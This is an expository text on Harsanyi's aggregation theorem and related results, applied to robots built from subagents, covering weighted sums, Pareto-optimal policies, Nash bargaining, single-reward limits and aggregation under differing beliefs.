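Weymark objects that the sum depends on which numbers represent the rankings. A utility function represents a ranking, and other numbers can represent the same one. For example, we can replace each subagent's expected utility with e raised to the power of that utility, giving v1 and v2, and do the same for the robot. The robot's new number is then v1²·v2, a product rather than a sum, and it ranks every lottery as before. The theorem yields a sum because economists by convention choose numbers whose expected values rank lotteries.

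The two objections matter only if someone takes the weighted sum as evidence that the whole serves each subagent in proportion to how much it cares. Mongin wrote in 1994 that the evidence about people was largely against treating these utilities as measures of preference strength.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start from an observer who already has a measure of each member's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of these measures. For subagents, call the measures of interest s1 and s2. At first they assume only that each measure ranks riskless outcomes as the subagent does. Their key premise, Assumption H, is that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. They prove that s1 and s2 must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.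 Any other whole agent that meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore maximises a weighted sum of strengths of interest, though the weights may be unequal.

The proof compares two formulas that must rank the certain outcomes in the same order. One is s1 + s2, which ranks them by assumption. The other is some weighted sum of u1 and u2, which must exist because the extended ranking satisfies Harsanyi's premises. With square-root utilities, the two rankings can't match. The satisfaction levels (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) all tie under s1 + s2, but no weighted sum of square roots makes all three equal. If strengths of interest vary continuously and independently enough, the two formulas rank all outcomes the same way only if each u_i equals s_i apart from its zero and its unit.

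Assumption H excludes the cautious subagents of Sen's objection, and anybody who thinks subagents are cautious in this way will reject it. Fleurbaey and Mongin answer that H imposes on the utilitarian observer only what Harsanyi imposes on every observer. That is a good reply to a utilitarian, but the designer of a robot has no prior commitment to adding up strengths of interest, and a module in a robot may not have any strength of interest apart from its choices.

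### Which subagents there are

The theorem takes a list of subagents as given, and the whole agent's preferences don't determine that list. If U is the whole agent's utility function, then U = A + (U − A) for any utility function A, so U is the sum of the utilities of two subagents, A and U − A.

In the order "both", "delivered only", "charged only" and "neither", the robot's utility is (3, 2, 1, 0). Let A be (0, 1, 0, 1), the utility of a subagent that wants the battery flat. Subtracting A from the robot's utility leaves (3, 1, 1, −1), which we can assign to a second subagent. This subagent prefers a charged battery more strongly than the first prefers a flat one. The robot's utility is the sum of the two, with weights of 1 and 1, so strong Pareto holds and the robot's choices are unchanged. Someone who fears that an AI system contains a hostile subagent therefore cannot confirm or rule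 this out from the system's preferences alone.

The levels of a hierarchy are equally hard to recover. The warehouse controller's utility, 6·u1 + 3·u2 + u3, is the same whether a robot combines delivery with charging or a night system combines charging with the locks.

Overlapping subagents, like the one that counts completed jobs, add another difficulty because many sets of weights then fit the same list. In an example from Fleurbaey and Mongin, the whole agent has the same utility as one of its subagents, yet one of the weighted sums that describe it gives that subagent a negative weight.

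Evidence for one list of subagents over another has to come from outside the whole agent's preferences. A designer who built two modules and gave each its own reward has such evidence. For a single network that nobody divided into modules, one would have to find parts whose preferences stay the same when the rest of the network changes, or similar evidence.

### When learning changes a subagent

Suppose more training teaches the battery subagent about fires. It still gives a charged battery 1 and a flat one 0, but it now gives a battery fire −9. Harsanyi's theorem gives separate weights for the old and new utilities, which could be 2 and 1 before the training and 1 and 50 after it. Sen counted this against the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, which he thought needs weights that do not depend on the utilities being added.

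Mongin's rule, which covers every possible list of utilities, meets this demand because its weights never change. They stay fixed mainly because of his condition that the ranking of two lotteries may depend only on the subagents' utilities for those two lotteries. Some reasonable-looking rules break this condition. Suppose the designer rescales each subagent's utility to run from 0 to 1, and then applies the weights 2 and 1. Before the robot knows about fires, it gives up a sure charge for any chance of delivery above one half. Once it knows about them, the battery subagent's utilities run from −9 to 1 before rescaling, so rescaling shrinks the gap between a charged and a flat battery to a tenth of its former size. The robot now gives up a sure charge for any chance of delivery above 1 in 20, although neither subagent's preferences about parcels or charging have changed. Under Mongin's condition,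 the threshold stays at one half.

The four axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single time, so they do not require it to follow such a rule while it learns. A designer would have to build the rule in. The rule also needs a unit that keeps its meaning as the subagent changes. The subagent's preferences do not provide one, but the scale on which the designer wrote the reward might.

Without such a unit, compromise is impossible. Mongin proves that if the rule has to give the same ranking whatever units the subagents' utilities come in, and also satisfies strong Pareto and the condition about pairs, then the whole always shares the strict preferences of one particular subagent. To see why, suppose that two subagents both had positive weights and disagreed about two lotteries, and that the weighted sum favoured the first subagent's choice. Multiplying the second subagent's utility by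 a large enough number would leave its preferences unchanged but make the weighted sum favour its choice, so the ranking would depend on the units.

If the subagents' utilities have comparable units, a designer can also require the whole agent to be indifferent to swapping two subagents' utility levels. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that, given independence and a strict Pareto condition, the weights must then all be equal. This requirement makes sense only for a rule that covers many possible lists of utilities, because with a single list one can always make the weights equal by changing the units.

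### Building the sum into a machine

An agent can maximize a weighted sum without having a part that does the adding, but some designers have built one in. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. For each available action, every subagent reports a *Q-value*, its estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds these values and takes the action with the highest sum. This is Harsanyi's formula with every weight equal to 1, because each reward already includes its weight.

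A Q-value depends on what the agent will do after the current action, so each subagent must assume something about the agent's later actions. The learning algorithm Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the next action that looks best to the subagent. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole agent reaches the best overall behaviour if each subagent uses Sarsa, but falls short of it if each uses Q-learning.

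In Harsanyi's formula, the whole agent's expected utility for a lottery p is u1·p + u2·p, with the same p in both terms. If each subagent expects to control all later actions, each evaluates the lottery that would result from its own control, so the two lotteries differ. The arbitrator then adds expected utilities for two futures that cannot both happen.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how badly this can go, and it fits the delivery robot. At every step the robot can deliver the parcel for a reward of 2, charge its battery for a reward of 1, or wait. Either job ends the day, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. If the robot waits, the delivery subagent expects to deliver at the next step, which is worth 1.8, and the battery subagent expects to charge at that step, which is worth 0.9.

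| Action now | Delivery subagent | Battery subagent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

So the robot waits, and since the numbers are the same at every step, it never does either job. This differs from the puzzle of the donkey that starves between two identical piles of hay, because one job is more attractive than the other. Laroche and colleagues point out that random choices would not solve the problem.

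In general, the values of each subagent's own best future add up to at least as much as any single future can achieve for the sum. The total is higher when the subagents disagree about what to do next. This can stall the agent in states that Laroche and colleagues call *attractors*. An agent can also wander forever among a set of such states without reaching any goal. Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot arise if no subagent ever rates an action as worse than wasting a turn, but few tasks meet this condition. In navigation, for example, a step away from a goal is worse than standing still.

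To fix this, each subagent can base its values on the actions the arbitrator will actually choose. If the robot is going to deliver at the next step, waiting is worth 1.8 to the delivery subagent and nothing to the battery subagent. The total of 1.8 is less than the 2 for delivering immediately, so the robot delivers. Laroche and colleagues prove that this method makes the same updates as a single learner trained on the total reward when every subagent sees the full state of the world, but they can't guarantee that learning converges when each subagent sees only part of it.

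They also tested the methods on a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which a character collects fruit in a maze. The subagents that each expected to be in control did well without noise but became very unstable with it. Those that based their values on the arbitrator's actual choices scored about as well without noise and also tolerated it. The faulty sum can therefore go unnoticed in an easy environment.

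*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) later used the correct version to explain a robot's choices. The robot views a scene through a camera, and a separate network for each component of the reward scores every point in the image as a place to act. The robot acts at the point with the highest total. Each network learns from the action that the whole robot would take next, so in principle the robot behaves like one network trained on the sum of the rewards, and an observer who saw only its choices could not tell which design it used.

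## Is every efficient compromise among subagents a weighted sum?

A designer who builds an agent out of subagents does not have to make it add up their values. The robot's delivery and battery subagents could bargain over each decision, or the robot could always favour whichever of them is worse off. If such an arrangement is efficient and the agent can randomise, each single choice maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' values, but the agent's preferences as a whole need not be a weighted sum.

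A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation it might meet. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available policy is better for one subagent and at least as good for all the others. Two results connect subagents with weighted sums, and writers often conflate them.

Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights for the whole agent's entire ranking of lotteries. Another result is that if the agent can randomise, each Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the subagents' utilities over the available policies. This result does not assume that the whole agent has preferences, but the weights may differ between policies and between sets of available options.

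In the abstract of *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) credit Harsanyi with the result about Pareto-optimal policies, and the paper proves it in a different way. Diffractor's forum post *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* presents Harsanyi's theorem and that result as closely related but separate.

### The supporting line

Critch and Russell consider an AI system that serves two parties, such as companies or states, but their argument applies equally to two subagents. They assume that the agent can mix policies by picking one at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and following it from then on. A subagent's expected utility from the mixture is then the average of its expected utilities from the separate policies, weighted by those probabilities.

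Suppose the robot has three policies. It can deliver all day, which gives the delivery subagent 10 and the battery subagent 0, written (10, 0). It can charge all day, for (0, 10). Or it can divide the day and lose time driving back and forth, for (4, 4).

If the robot can't randomise, (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal, since each of the other two policies is worse for one subagent. But no weights select it. With weight w on delivery and 1 − w on charging, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, and one of the first two scores is always at least 5.

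A coin flip between the two full-day policies gives (5, 5), which both subagents prefer to (4, 4). So once the robot can randomise, the (4, 4) policy, which maximises no weighted sum, is no longer Pareto-optimal.

If dividing the day gives (6, 6) instead, the coin flip doesn't beat it. Dividing the day then has the highest weighted sum, 6, for any w between 0.4 and 0.6, because 10w and 10(1 − w) are both at most 6.

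The general argument is geometric. Each policy gives the two subagents a pair of expected utilities, which can be plotted as a point. Mixing two policies produces every point on the straight line between their points, so the attainable set is convex. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, no attainable point is better for both subagents. The better points, which lie above and to the right of the policy's point, also form a convex set. Two convex sets that do not overlap can be separated by a straight line, which here must pass through the policy's point. The line has the equation w1·u1 + w2·u2 = constant, and the policy maximises this weighted sum over all attainable points. Neither weight can be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit in both directions.

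Critch and Russell call this the Polytope Lemma, a polytope being a shape with flat sides and corners in any number of dimensions. A corner such as (6, 6) maximizes the weighted sum for a range of weights, but a point partway along an edge does so for only one ratio of weights. For example, a fair coin flip between (10, 0) and (6, 6) gives an expected (8, 3), which is Pareto-optimal and needs weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.4. With those weights, every other mixture of (10, 0) and (6, 6) also scores 6, so maximizing the weighted sum does not pick out (8, 3) in particular.

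Critch and Russell's lemma also includes the converse, that any policy that maximises a sum with non-negative weights is Pareto-optimal. That is not quite right. Suppose two options give a pair of subagents utilities of (10, 0) and (10, 5). With weights of 1 and 0 both options score 10, but the first is not Pareto-optimal. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that maximising a sum with strictly positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal point, and that every Pareto-optimal point maximises such a sum if the attainable set has flat sides. So if a robot has finitely many policies to mix, its Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some sum with strictly positive weights, alone or in a tie.

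If the attainable set is curved, a Pareto-optimal point may not maximize any weighted sum whose weights are all positive. For example, if the attainable points fill a quarter of a disc of radius 10, the point (10, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but when the battery subagent has any positive weight, a point slightly further up the arc scores higher. Che and colleagues prove that a point is Pareto-optimal exactly when it survives a series of rounds, at most one per subagent. Each round keeps only the remaining points with the highest weighted sum, and all the weights in the last round are positive. The robot that puts safety strictly first and uses delivery to break ties works this way.

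### Agents that cannot toss a coin

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, observes that randomised policies are hard to explain because a random-number generator determines part of the decision. Doctors, for example, may want to know why two patients in the same condition got different treatments.

Without randomising, the attainable set can have dents, and maximising a weighted sum never selects the policies inside them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* therefore treats the policies that are best for some weights as a separate group. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) demonstrates the problem with a simple choice among several fixed options and recommends instead minimising the Tchebycheff score, which is the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 6 for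 (4, 4) and 10 for each full-day policy, so this method selects (4, 4).

An agent may be able to randomise without a random-number generator. The robot could deliver on days when the first parcel's tracking number is even and charge on days when it is odd. If the subagents think even and odd numbers are equally likely, this is equivalent to a coin flip. If their utilities add up over days, alternating between delivering and charging also gives each of them an average of 5 a day.

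In a *Markov decision process*, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step, the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) reports that such an agent can reach every attainable combination of long-run rewards with a *stationary* policy, one that chooses actions (perhaps at random) based only on the current state. The set of attainable combinations is again a convex polytope.

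### A bargainer whose weights depend on the menu

In 1950, John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems. Each party has a zero point, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement, and the solution is the attainable outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over those zero points. A composite agent could settle its subagents' conflicts this way. The product requires a zero point for each subagent but, unlike a weighted sum, no common unit, because doubling one subagent's utilities doubles every product without changing their order.

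If the robot can mix (10, 0) and (0, 10) in any proportions, a Nash bargainer picks (5, 5), which has the largest product, 25. This point maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. If a full day of delivery is instead worth 20, the options are mixtures of (20, 0) and (0, 10). The bargainer then picks (10, 5), which has a product of 50 and maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

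Each of the Nash bargainer's two choices maximizes a weighted sum, but a whole with constant weights can't make both. With equal weights it would take (20, 0) from the second menu, and with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 it would take (0, 10) from the first.

| Options to mix | Nash bargainer | Max-min rule | Weights that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 1/2 and 1/2 |
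| (20, 0) and (0, 10) | (10, 5) | (6.7, 6.7) | 1/3 and 2/3 |

The *max-min rule* in the third column picks the point where the worse-off subagent does best. On the second menu it picks a different point from the Nash bargainer, but the same weights fit both choices because they give every mixture on that menu the same weighted sum. Someone who knew the menu and the weights could not tell which of the two rules the robot follows.

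Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to the Nash bargainer because the bargainer violates independence. It satisfies Pareto indifference, since its score depends only on the subagents' expected utilities. But independence requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as either, and the bargainer scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 and their even mixture at 25.

Many other rules also look like weighted sums when each menu is considered separately. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that any policy with the best score is Pareto-optimal if the score always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same. By the supporting-line argument, that policy also maximises some weighted sum. The paper's theorem also shows that an agent with two objectives needs to mix at most two non-random policies.

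Conversely, a weighted sum's choice can be described as a bargain. In a generalised version of Nash's solution, each party has a bargaining power, and the gains are raised to those powers before they are multiplied. Che and colleagues show that each subagent's power is its weight times its utility at the chosen point, divided by the sum of these products. For (8, 3) with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 4.8 and 1.2, so the powers are 0.8 and 0.2. A single efficient choice is therefore no evidence that the subagents' utilities were added rather than bargained over.

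Nash bargaining and weighted sums can lead to different choices from a single menu if the agent can't randomise. Given the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a Nash bargainer takes (4, 4), because its product is 16 and the others' are 0, but no weighted sum selects it. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (Nakamura, 2025) studies bargaining on such menus. Nash's argument relied on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that removing options nobody chose does not change the choice. Critics have long objected to this condition. Nakamura weakens it and finds that, together with standard axioms, it still leads to weighted products of rescaled utilities, with weights that depend on the agreement being evaluated.

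### Efficiency across several menus

Changing weights from menu to menu can be inefficient. Suppose the robot doesn't know in the morning which of the two menus it will face, and each is equally likely. If it strikes a new Nash bargain on each menu, the subagents get (5, 5) half the time and (10, 5) half the time, an average of (7.5, 5). If it instead charges all day on the first menu, for (0, 10), and delivers all day on the second, for (20, 0), they average (10, 5), which is better for the delivery subagent and no worse for the battery subagent.

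The better plan has constant weights. Any weight on delivery between 1/3 and 1/2 recommends it on both menus. Critch and Russell prove the general version. If the two parties agree about the probabilities, a policy is Pareto-optimal only if one pair of weights guides every step of it, whatever the agent has observed along the way. (The weights behave differently when beliefs differ.)

The outcome therefore depends on when the subagents bargain. If they bargain once, over a complete policy for every menu they might meet, the Nash solution here is the better plan, since (10, 5) has the largest product available. The robot would then act on constant weights all day. But those weights depend on the mix of menus that the subagents expected. If they had expected only the first menu, they would have agreed on (5, 5) and equal weights.

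Weights that change with the menu can also be justified. The *relative utilitarian* rule rescales each subagent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 on the current menu and then adds them. On the robot's two menus, this gives the same weight ratios as the Nash bargain, equal on the first and one to two on the second. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* shows that, over a random sequence of bargaining problems from a certain class, this rule gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that ignores the original units. That comparison excludes constant weights, because they need a common unit. If a designer has no way to compare the subagents' units, changing weights may be the best option.

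### When one reward can replace several

Designers usually train an artificial agent on a single reward, even when they care about several things. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward is enough. Their agent has several reward functions, and each policy has an expected total for each one, with later rewards counting for less. An *objective* is any rule that uses these totals to rank all policies. A single reward is enough for an objective if some reward that depends only on the current state and action produces the same ranking.

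Their Theorem 1 shows that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also reproduces it.

The theorem is about the full ranking of policies because reproducing a single policy is too weak a requirement. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward function. But training in a complicated environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

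A single reward generally can't reproduce max-min, which ranks policies by the lowest of their expected totals across the subagents' rewards. For example, max-min ranks policies with totals (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, because the lowest total of each is 0, but it ranks a coin flip between them higher, because the coin flip's totals are (5, 5). A single reward that ranked the two policies equally would give them the same expected total, and the coin flip would have that total too, so it couldn't rank higher. Skalse and Abate prove that the only exception is when one reward's expected total is never higher than any other's under any policy, in which case max-min ranks policies by that reward.

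A weighted sum can still help to find the max-min policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds it by searching for the weights that make the best achievable weighted sum as small as possible. On the menu of (20, 0) and (0, 10), with weight w on the first subagent, the best sum is the larger of 20w and 10(1 − w). Its minimum is about 6.7, at w = 1/3, and this is the utility that max-min guarantees to both subagents. But every mixture of the two options has the same weighted sum at those weights, so an agent that only maximised the weighted reward could choose (20, 0), which gives the battery subagent nothing.

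Skalse and Abate's max-min rule depends only on expected totals, and stationary policies can reach every attainable combination of those totals. The best max-min policy therefore needs no memory if it can randomise. This means that max-min's conflict with ordinary rewards can't be fully explained by Skalse and Abate's intuition that a max-min agent may have to remember how much of each reward it has collected, while an ordinary reward never requires memory. The rule can't be expressed as an ordinary reward because it can rank a mixture of two tied policies above both of them.

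They prove similar failures for the safety-first ranking and for two rankings that use thresholds. One threshold ranking maximises the second reward once the first has reached a set level, and the other counts how many rewards reach their levels. A designer who wants a robot to deliver as much as possible while keeping the chance of a charged battery above 80% generally can't express that goal with any single ordinary reward.

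### Why this theorem does not follow from Harsanyi's

Theorem 1 looks like Harsanyi's theorem with policies in place of lotteries, but Skalse and Abate give two reasons why it needs its own proof. First, its outcomes are complete histories of states and actions, and there may be infinitely many of them, while the version of Harsanyi's theorem they start from assumes finitely many outcomes. Second, Harsanyi's Pareto condition covers every lottery over the outcomes, while an agent in a particular environment can bring about only some of those lotteries.

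The second gap can make the theorem's conclusion fail. Suppose the robot controls its chance x of delivering the parcel and its chance y of charging the battery, but success at one job is always statistically independent of success at the other. Two of its lotteries that give both subagents the same expected utilities must have the same x and y, so they are the same lottery. Pareto indifference then holds automatically, whatever the whole agent prefers. The robot with a bonus for doing both jobs has expected utility 2x + y + xy, which is not a weighted sum, yet it violates none of the theorem's conditions. The lotteries that revealed a violation earlier, such as the coin flip between "both" and "neither", are not available.

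Skalse and Abate get around this by using the form of the reward. An ordinary reward adds up step by step, so a policy's expected total depends only on how often it leads to each action in each state, with later occurrences counting for less. The expected total is the dot product of the vector of these frequencies and the vector of rewards, just as expected utility was a dot product in Hänni's proof. The environment restricts which frequency vectors are possible, but a policy that sometimes takes every action in each state leaves room for small changes in every direction the environment allows, just as the uniform lottery gave every outcome some probability to lose. Two policies with the same totals for all the original rewards must also have the same total for the single reward, so no such change can alter the single reward's total unless it alters the total for at least one of the originals.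 The rest of the proof uses the same linear algebra as Hänni's.

Their premises do not include Pareto indifference because their definition of an objective already contains it. Under that definition, an objective ranks policies only by their totals for the given rewards.

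## What happens when subagents hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the subagents and the whole agent all use the same probabilities. In most decisions, though, the probabilities aren't given, so each subagent has to form its own estimates, and these can differ. For example, the robot's subagents may disagree about how likely it is that a road on its route is flooded.

The standard theory of such decisions, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, replaces lotteries with *acts*. An act specifies an outcome for every way the world might be, and the agent judges how likely each of these is. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences over acts meet his axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and a probability for every event. Harsanyi's premises can be restated for acts, but then the weighted sum no longer works.

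### A bet that both subagents want

Suppose two subagents disagree about an event E, such as rain before noon. Subagent 1 gives E a probability of 0.9, and subagent 2 gives it 0.1. They can make a bet in which subagent 1 gains one unit of utility and subagent 2 loses one if E happens, with the payoffs reversed if it doesn't. Each subagent expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units of utility from the bet.

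A whole agent that weights its two subagents equally adds +1 and −1 and gets 0 whether or not it rains, so the bet's expected utility is 0 whatever the agent believes about rain. The agent is therefore indifferent between betting and not betting, even though both subagents strictly prefer to bet, which violates weak Pareto.

Unequal weights can fix this for one bet but not for all of them. A whole that has weights of 2 and 1 and gives E a probability of 0.7 expects 0.4 from the bet, so it accepts. If the loss rises from 1 to 8 and the gain stays at 1, each subagent expects 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and still wants the bet. But the whole loses 6 if E happens and 15 if it doesn't, so it refuses the bet whatever probability it gives E.

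No combination of positive weights and a single belief works for every act. Suppose the whole gives E probability p, and the options include coin flips whose odds everyone accepts. Pareto indifference then implies that the whole's expected utility for an act is a constant plus a weighted sum of the subagents' expected utilities, each calculated from that subagent's own beliefs. Beliefs don't matter for an act that has the same outcome whatever happens, so the whole's utility for outcomes weights the subagents' utilities by the same w1 and w2.

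Suppose an act is improved only by giving subagent 1 one more unit of utility if E happens. Subagent 1 gives E probability 0.9, so its expected utility rises by 0.9, and the whole agent's must rise by 0.9·w1. But the whole agent's utility if E happens rises by w1, and it gives E probability p, so its expected utility rises by p·w1. These are equal only if p = 0.9 or w1 = 0. The same improvement for subagent 2, which gives E probability 0.1, shows that p = 0.1 or w2 = 0. Since p can't be both 0.9 and 0.1, at least one subagent has zero weight.

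### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved the general result for Savage's framework. It assumes that the subagents and the whole agent all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the whole agent respects one of the Pareto conditions, and that the subagents are diverse enough. Their utilities may be independent, as those of the delivery and battery subagents are, and their probabilities may be independent too, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The conclusion depends on which kind of diversity holds.

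| What is independent | Under Pareto indifference, or weak Pareto with minimal agreement | Under strong Pareto with minimal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | The whole has one subagent's probabilities | All subagents must have the same probabilities |
| Probabilities | The whole has one subagent's utility function, or possibly its reverse under Pareto indifference | All subagents must have the same utility function, apart from its zero and unit |
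| Both | One subagent supplies both | No such whole exists |

With two subagents, the conditions are easy to meet. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that they are met whenever the subagents' probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled copy of the other or of the other's negative.

In the top row, where the utilities are independent, the argument about E applies to each subagent separately, so the whole can give weight only to subagents whose beliefs match its own exactly. A robot with ten subagents, nine of which have the same beliefs, can add up the utilities of those nine and ignore the tenth without violating Pareto indifference. The second row covers subagents that have the same utility function but different beliefs. A whole that shares their utility function and averages their probabilities satisfies every Pareto condition.

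The theorem doesn't distinguish large disagreements from small ones, but large ones matter much more in practice. If the subagents give E probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, both want a bet with a gain of 1 only if the loss is below about 1.04. A whole that weights them equally avoids a loss of at most about 0.04 by turning the bet down. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both subagents accept any loss below 9, so the whole can lose almost 8 by taking the bet.

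One of Savage's assumptions is that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Mongin's standard counterexample is an insurance policy, because money may be worth less to its owner if the owner is dead. Without this assumption the impossibility disappears. The whole can simply add the subagents' expected utilities, each calculated from that subagent's own beliefs. For the subagents that disagree about E, and with w1 and w2 both equal to 1, the whole then maximises

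0.9·u1 + 0.1·u2 in the case where E happens, plus 0.1·u1 + 0.9·u2 in the case where it doesn't.

This whole satisfies strong Pareto and accepts both bets. But it cares nine times as much about subagent 1 as about subagent 2 if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry, although neither subagent cares about the rain itself. Its choices also no longer reveal what it believes, because they fit a probability of one half for E as well as they fit 0.99, if its utilities in the two cases are adjusted to match. Mongin concludes that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". He then tests a middle position, in which answers to hypothetical questions fix the probabilities, and finds that the dictatorship results return for any set of states in which the subagents' utilities are diverse enough.

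### Weights that follow the evidence

If two parties with different beliefs were designing an agent to serve them both, they would choose one whose weights on their utilities depend on what happens. Critch and Russell show this with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but they disagree about what it will be. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and 10% sure that it will be green, and Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Each knows what the other believes. The robot will see the cake before it decides.

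Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. The alternatives are robots that maximise a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with fixed weights that add up to 1.

| The robot's rule | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the bet | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
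| Weight on Alice below 1/3 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Weight between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Weight above 2/3 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

With a fixed weight, the colour doesn't affect how the robot divides the cake, because it doesn't change how much anybody enjoys it. The exceptions are weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3, where two divisions tie and the robot could let the colour break the tie. Critch and Russell check these cases too. With a weight of 1/3 on Alice, for example, the robot could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. Bob then expects 29, but Alice expects only 18. Whatever the fixed weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less, whereas both would expect 27 from the bet.

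Critch and Russell's main result, their Theorem 3, describes what a Pareto-optimal agent must do instead. Let w1 and w2 be the weights at the start, and let o be everything the agent has observed so far. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

w1·P1(o)·E1[u1] + w2·P2(o)·E2[u2].

Here E1[u1] is the utility that party 1 would expect from the action, given its own beliefs and the observations. P1(o) is the probability that party 1 initially assigned to those observations, given the actions the agent took. The agent therefore judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by how well that party predicted what the agent saw.

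If the robot starts with equal weights and the cake is red, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the ratio becomes 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30. If the cake is green, the ratio becomes 1:9 and Bob gets the whole cake. Any starting ratio between 2:9 and 9:2 gives the same policy.

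The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Imagine that a coin, biased according to the weights, decides at the start whether the world works as Alice thinks and only her utility counts, or as Bob thinks and only his counts. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, so it is also a best policy for this single imaginary problem. An agent in that problem would use Bayes' rule to revise its estimate of how the coin fell as evidence arrives. If the weights are equal, seeing a red cake raises the probability that the coin fell Alice's way from 0.5 to 0.9. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, stresses that this only resembles updating a belief, because the number measures how much the agent favours Alice.

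If the parties have the same beliefs, P1(o) and P2(o) are always equal, so the weights stay constant. If their beliefs differ, the changes in weight compound. After three red cakes, the ratio of their weights is 729:1 if each party's predictions stay the same from one cake to the next. A party that gave probability zero to something the agent then observes permanently loses all its weight.

A composite agent's priorities could therefore change a great deal while all its subagents keep the same preferences. Someone who saw only its choices might conclude that training or damage had altered its values. The evidence that shifts the weights also need not matter to anyone. In Critch and Russell's example, two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, and whoever holds the stakes pays the one who was right.

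The result depends on two assumptions about the parties. Critch and Russell assume that each knows the other's beliefs and has nothing left to learn from them, so discussion will not remove their disagreement. They also note that such a contract helps only if the parties still honour it after the bet is settled. Once Bob has seen a red cake, he would rather go back to an equal split. If subagents can reopen their agreement whenever the evidence goes against them, the shifting weights will not last.

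### Is the agreement worth respecting?

In the cake example both parties expect to gain, but they can't both be right. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the colour, while an equal split gives them 40. Anyone with a single set of beliefs who cares equally about Alice and Bob will prefer the split.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to make the objection. Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, since the loser dies. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each prefers to fight. If they had similar beliefs, there would be no duel. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, society must also prefer the duel, because both gentlemen do. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to want the duel, not that society should forbid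 it.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a plan to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens support the bridge because they expect and want it to end the old way of life. The others support it because they expect and want it to bring a little convenience while leaving the old way of life intact. According to Mongin, an observer needs reasons to adopt a preference, and the mere fact that someone holds it is not one. The observer must therefore look to the citizens' own reasons, and because these conflict, nothing follows for or against the bridge.

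Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, any two individuals with different probabilities and opposite preferences between some pair of outcomes have infinitely many spurious agreements.

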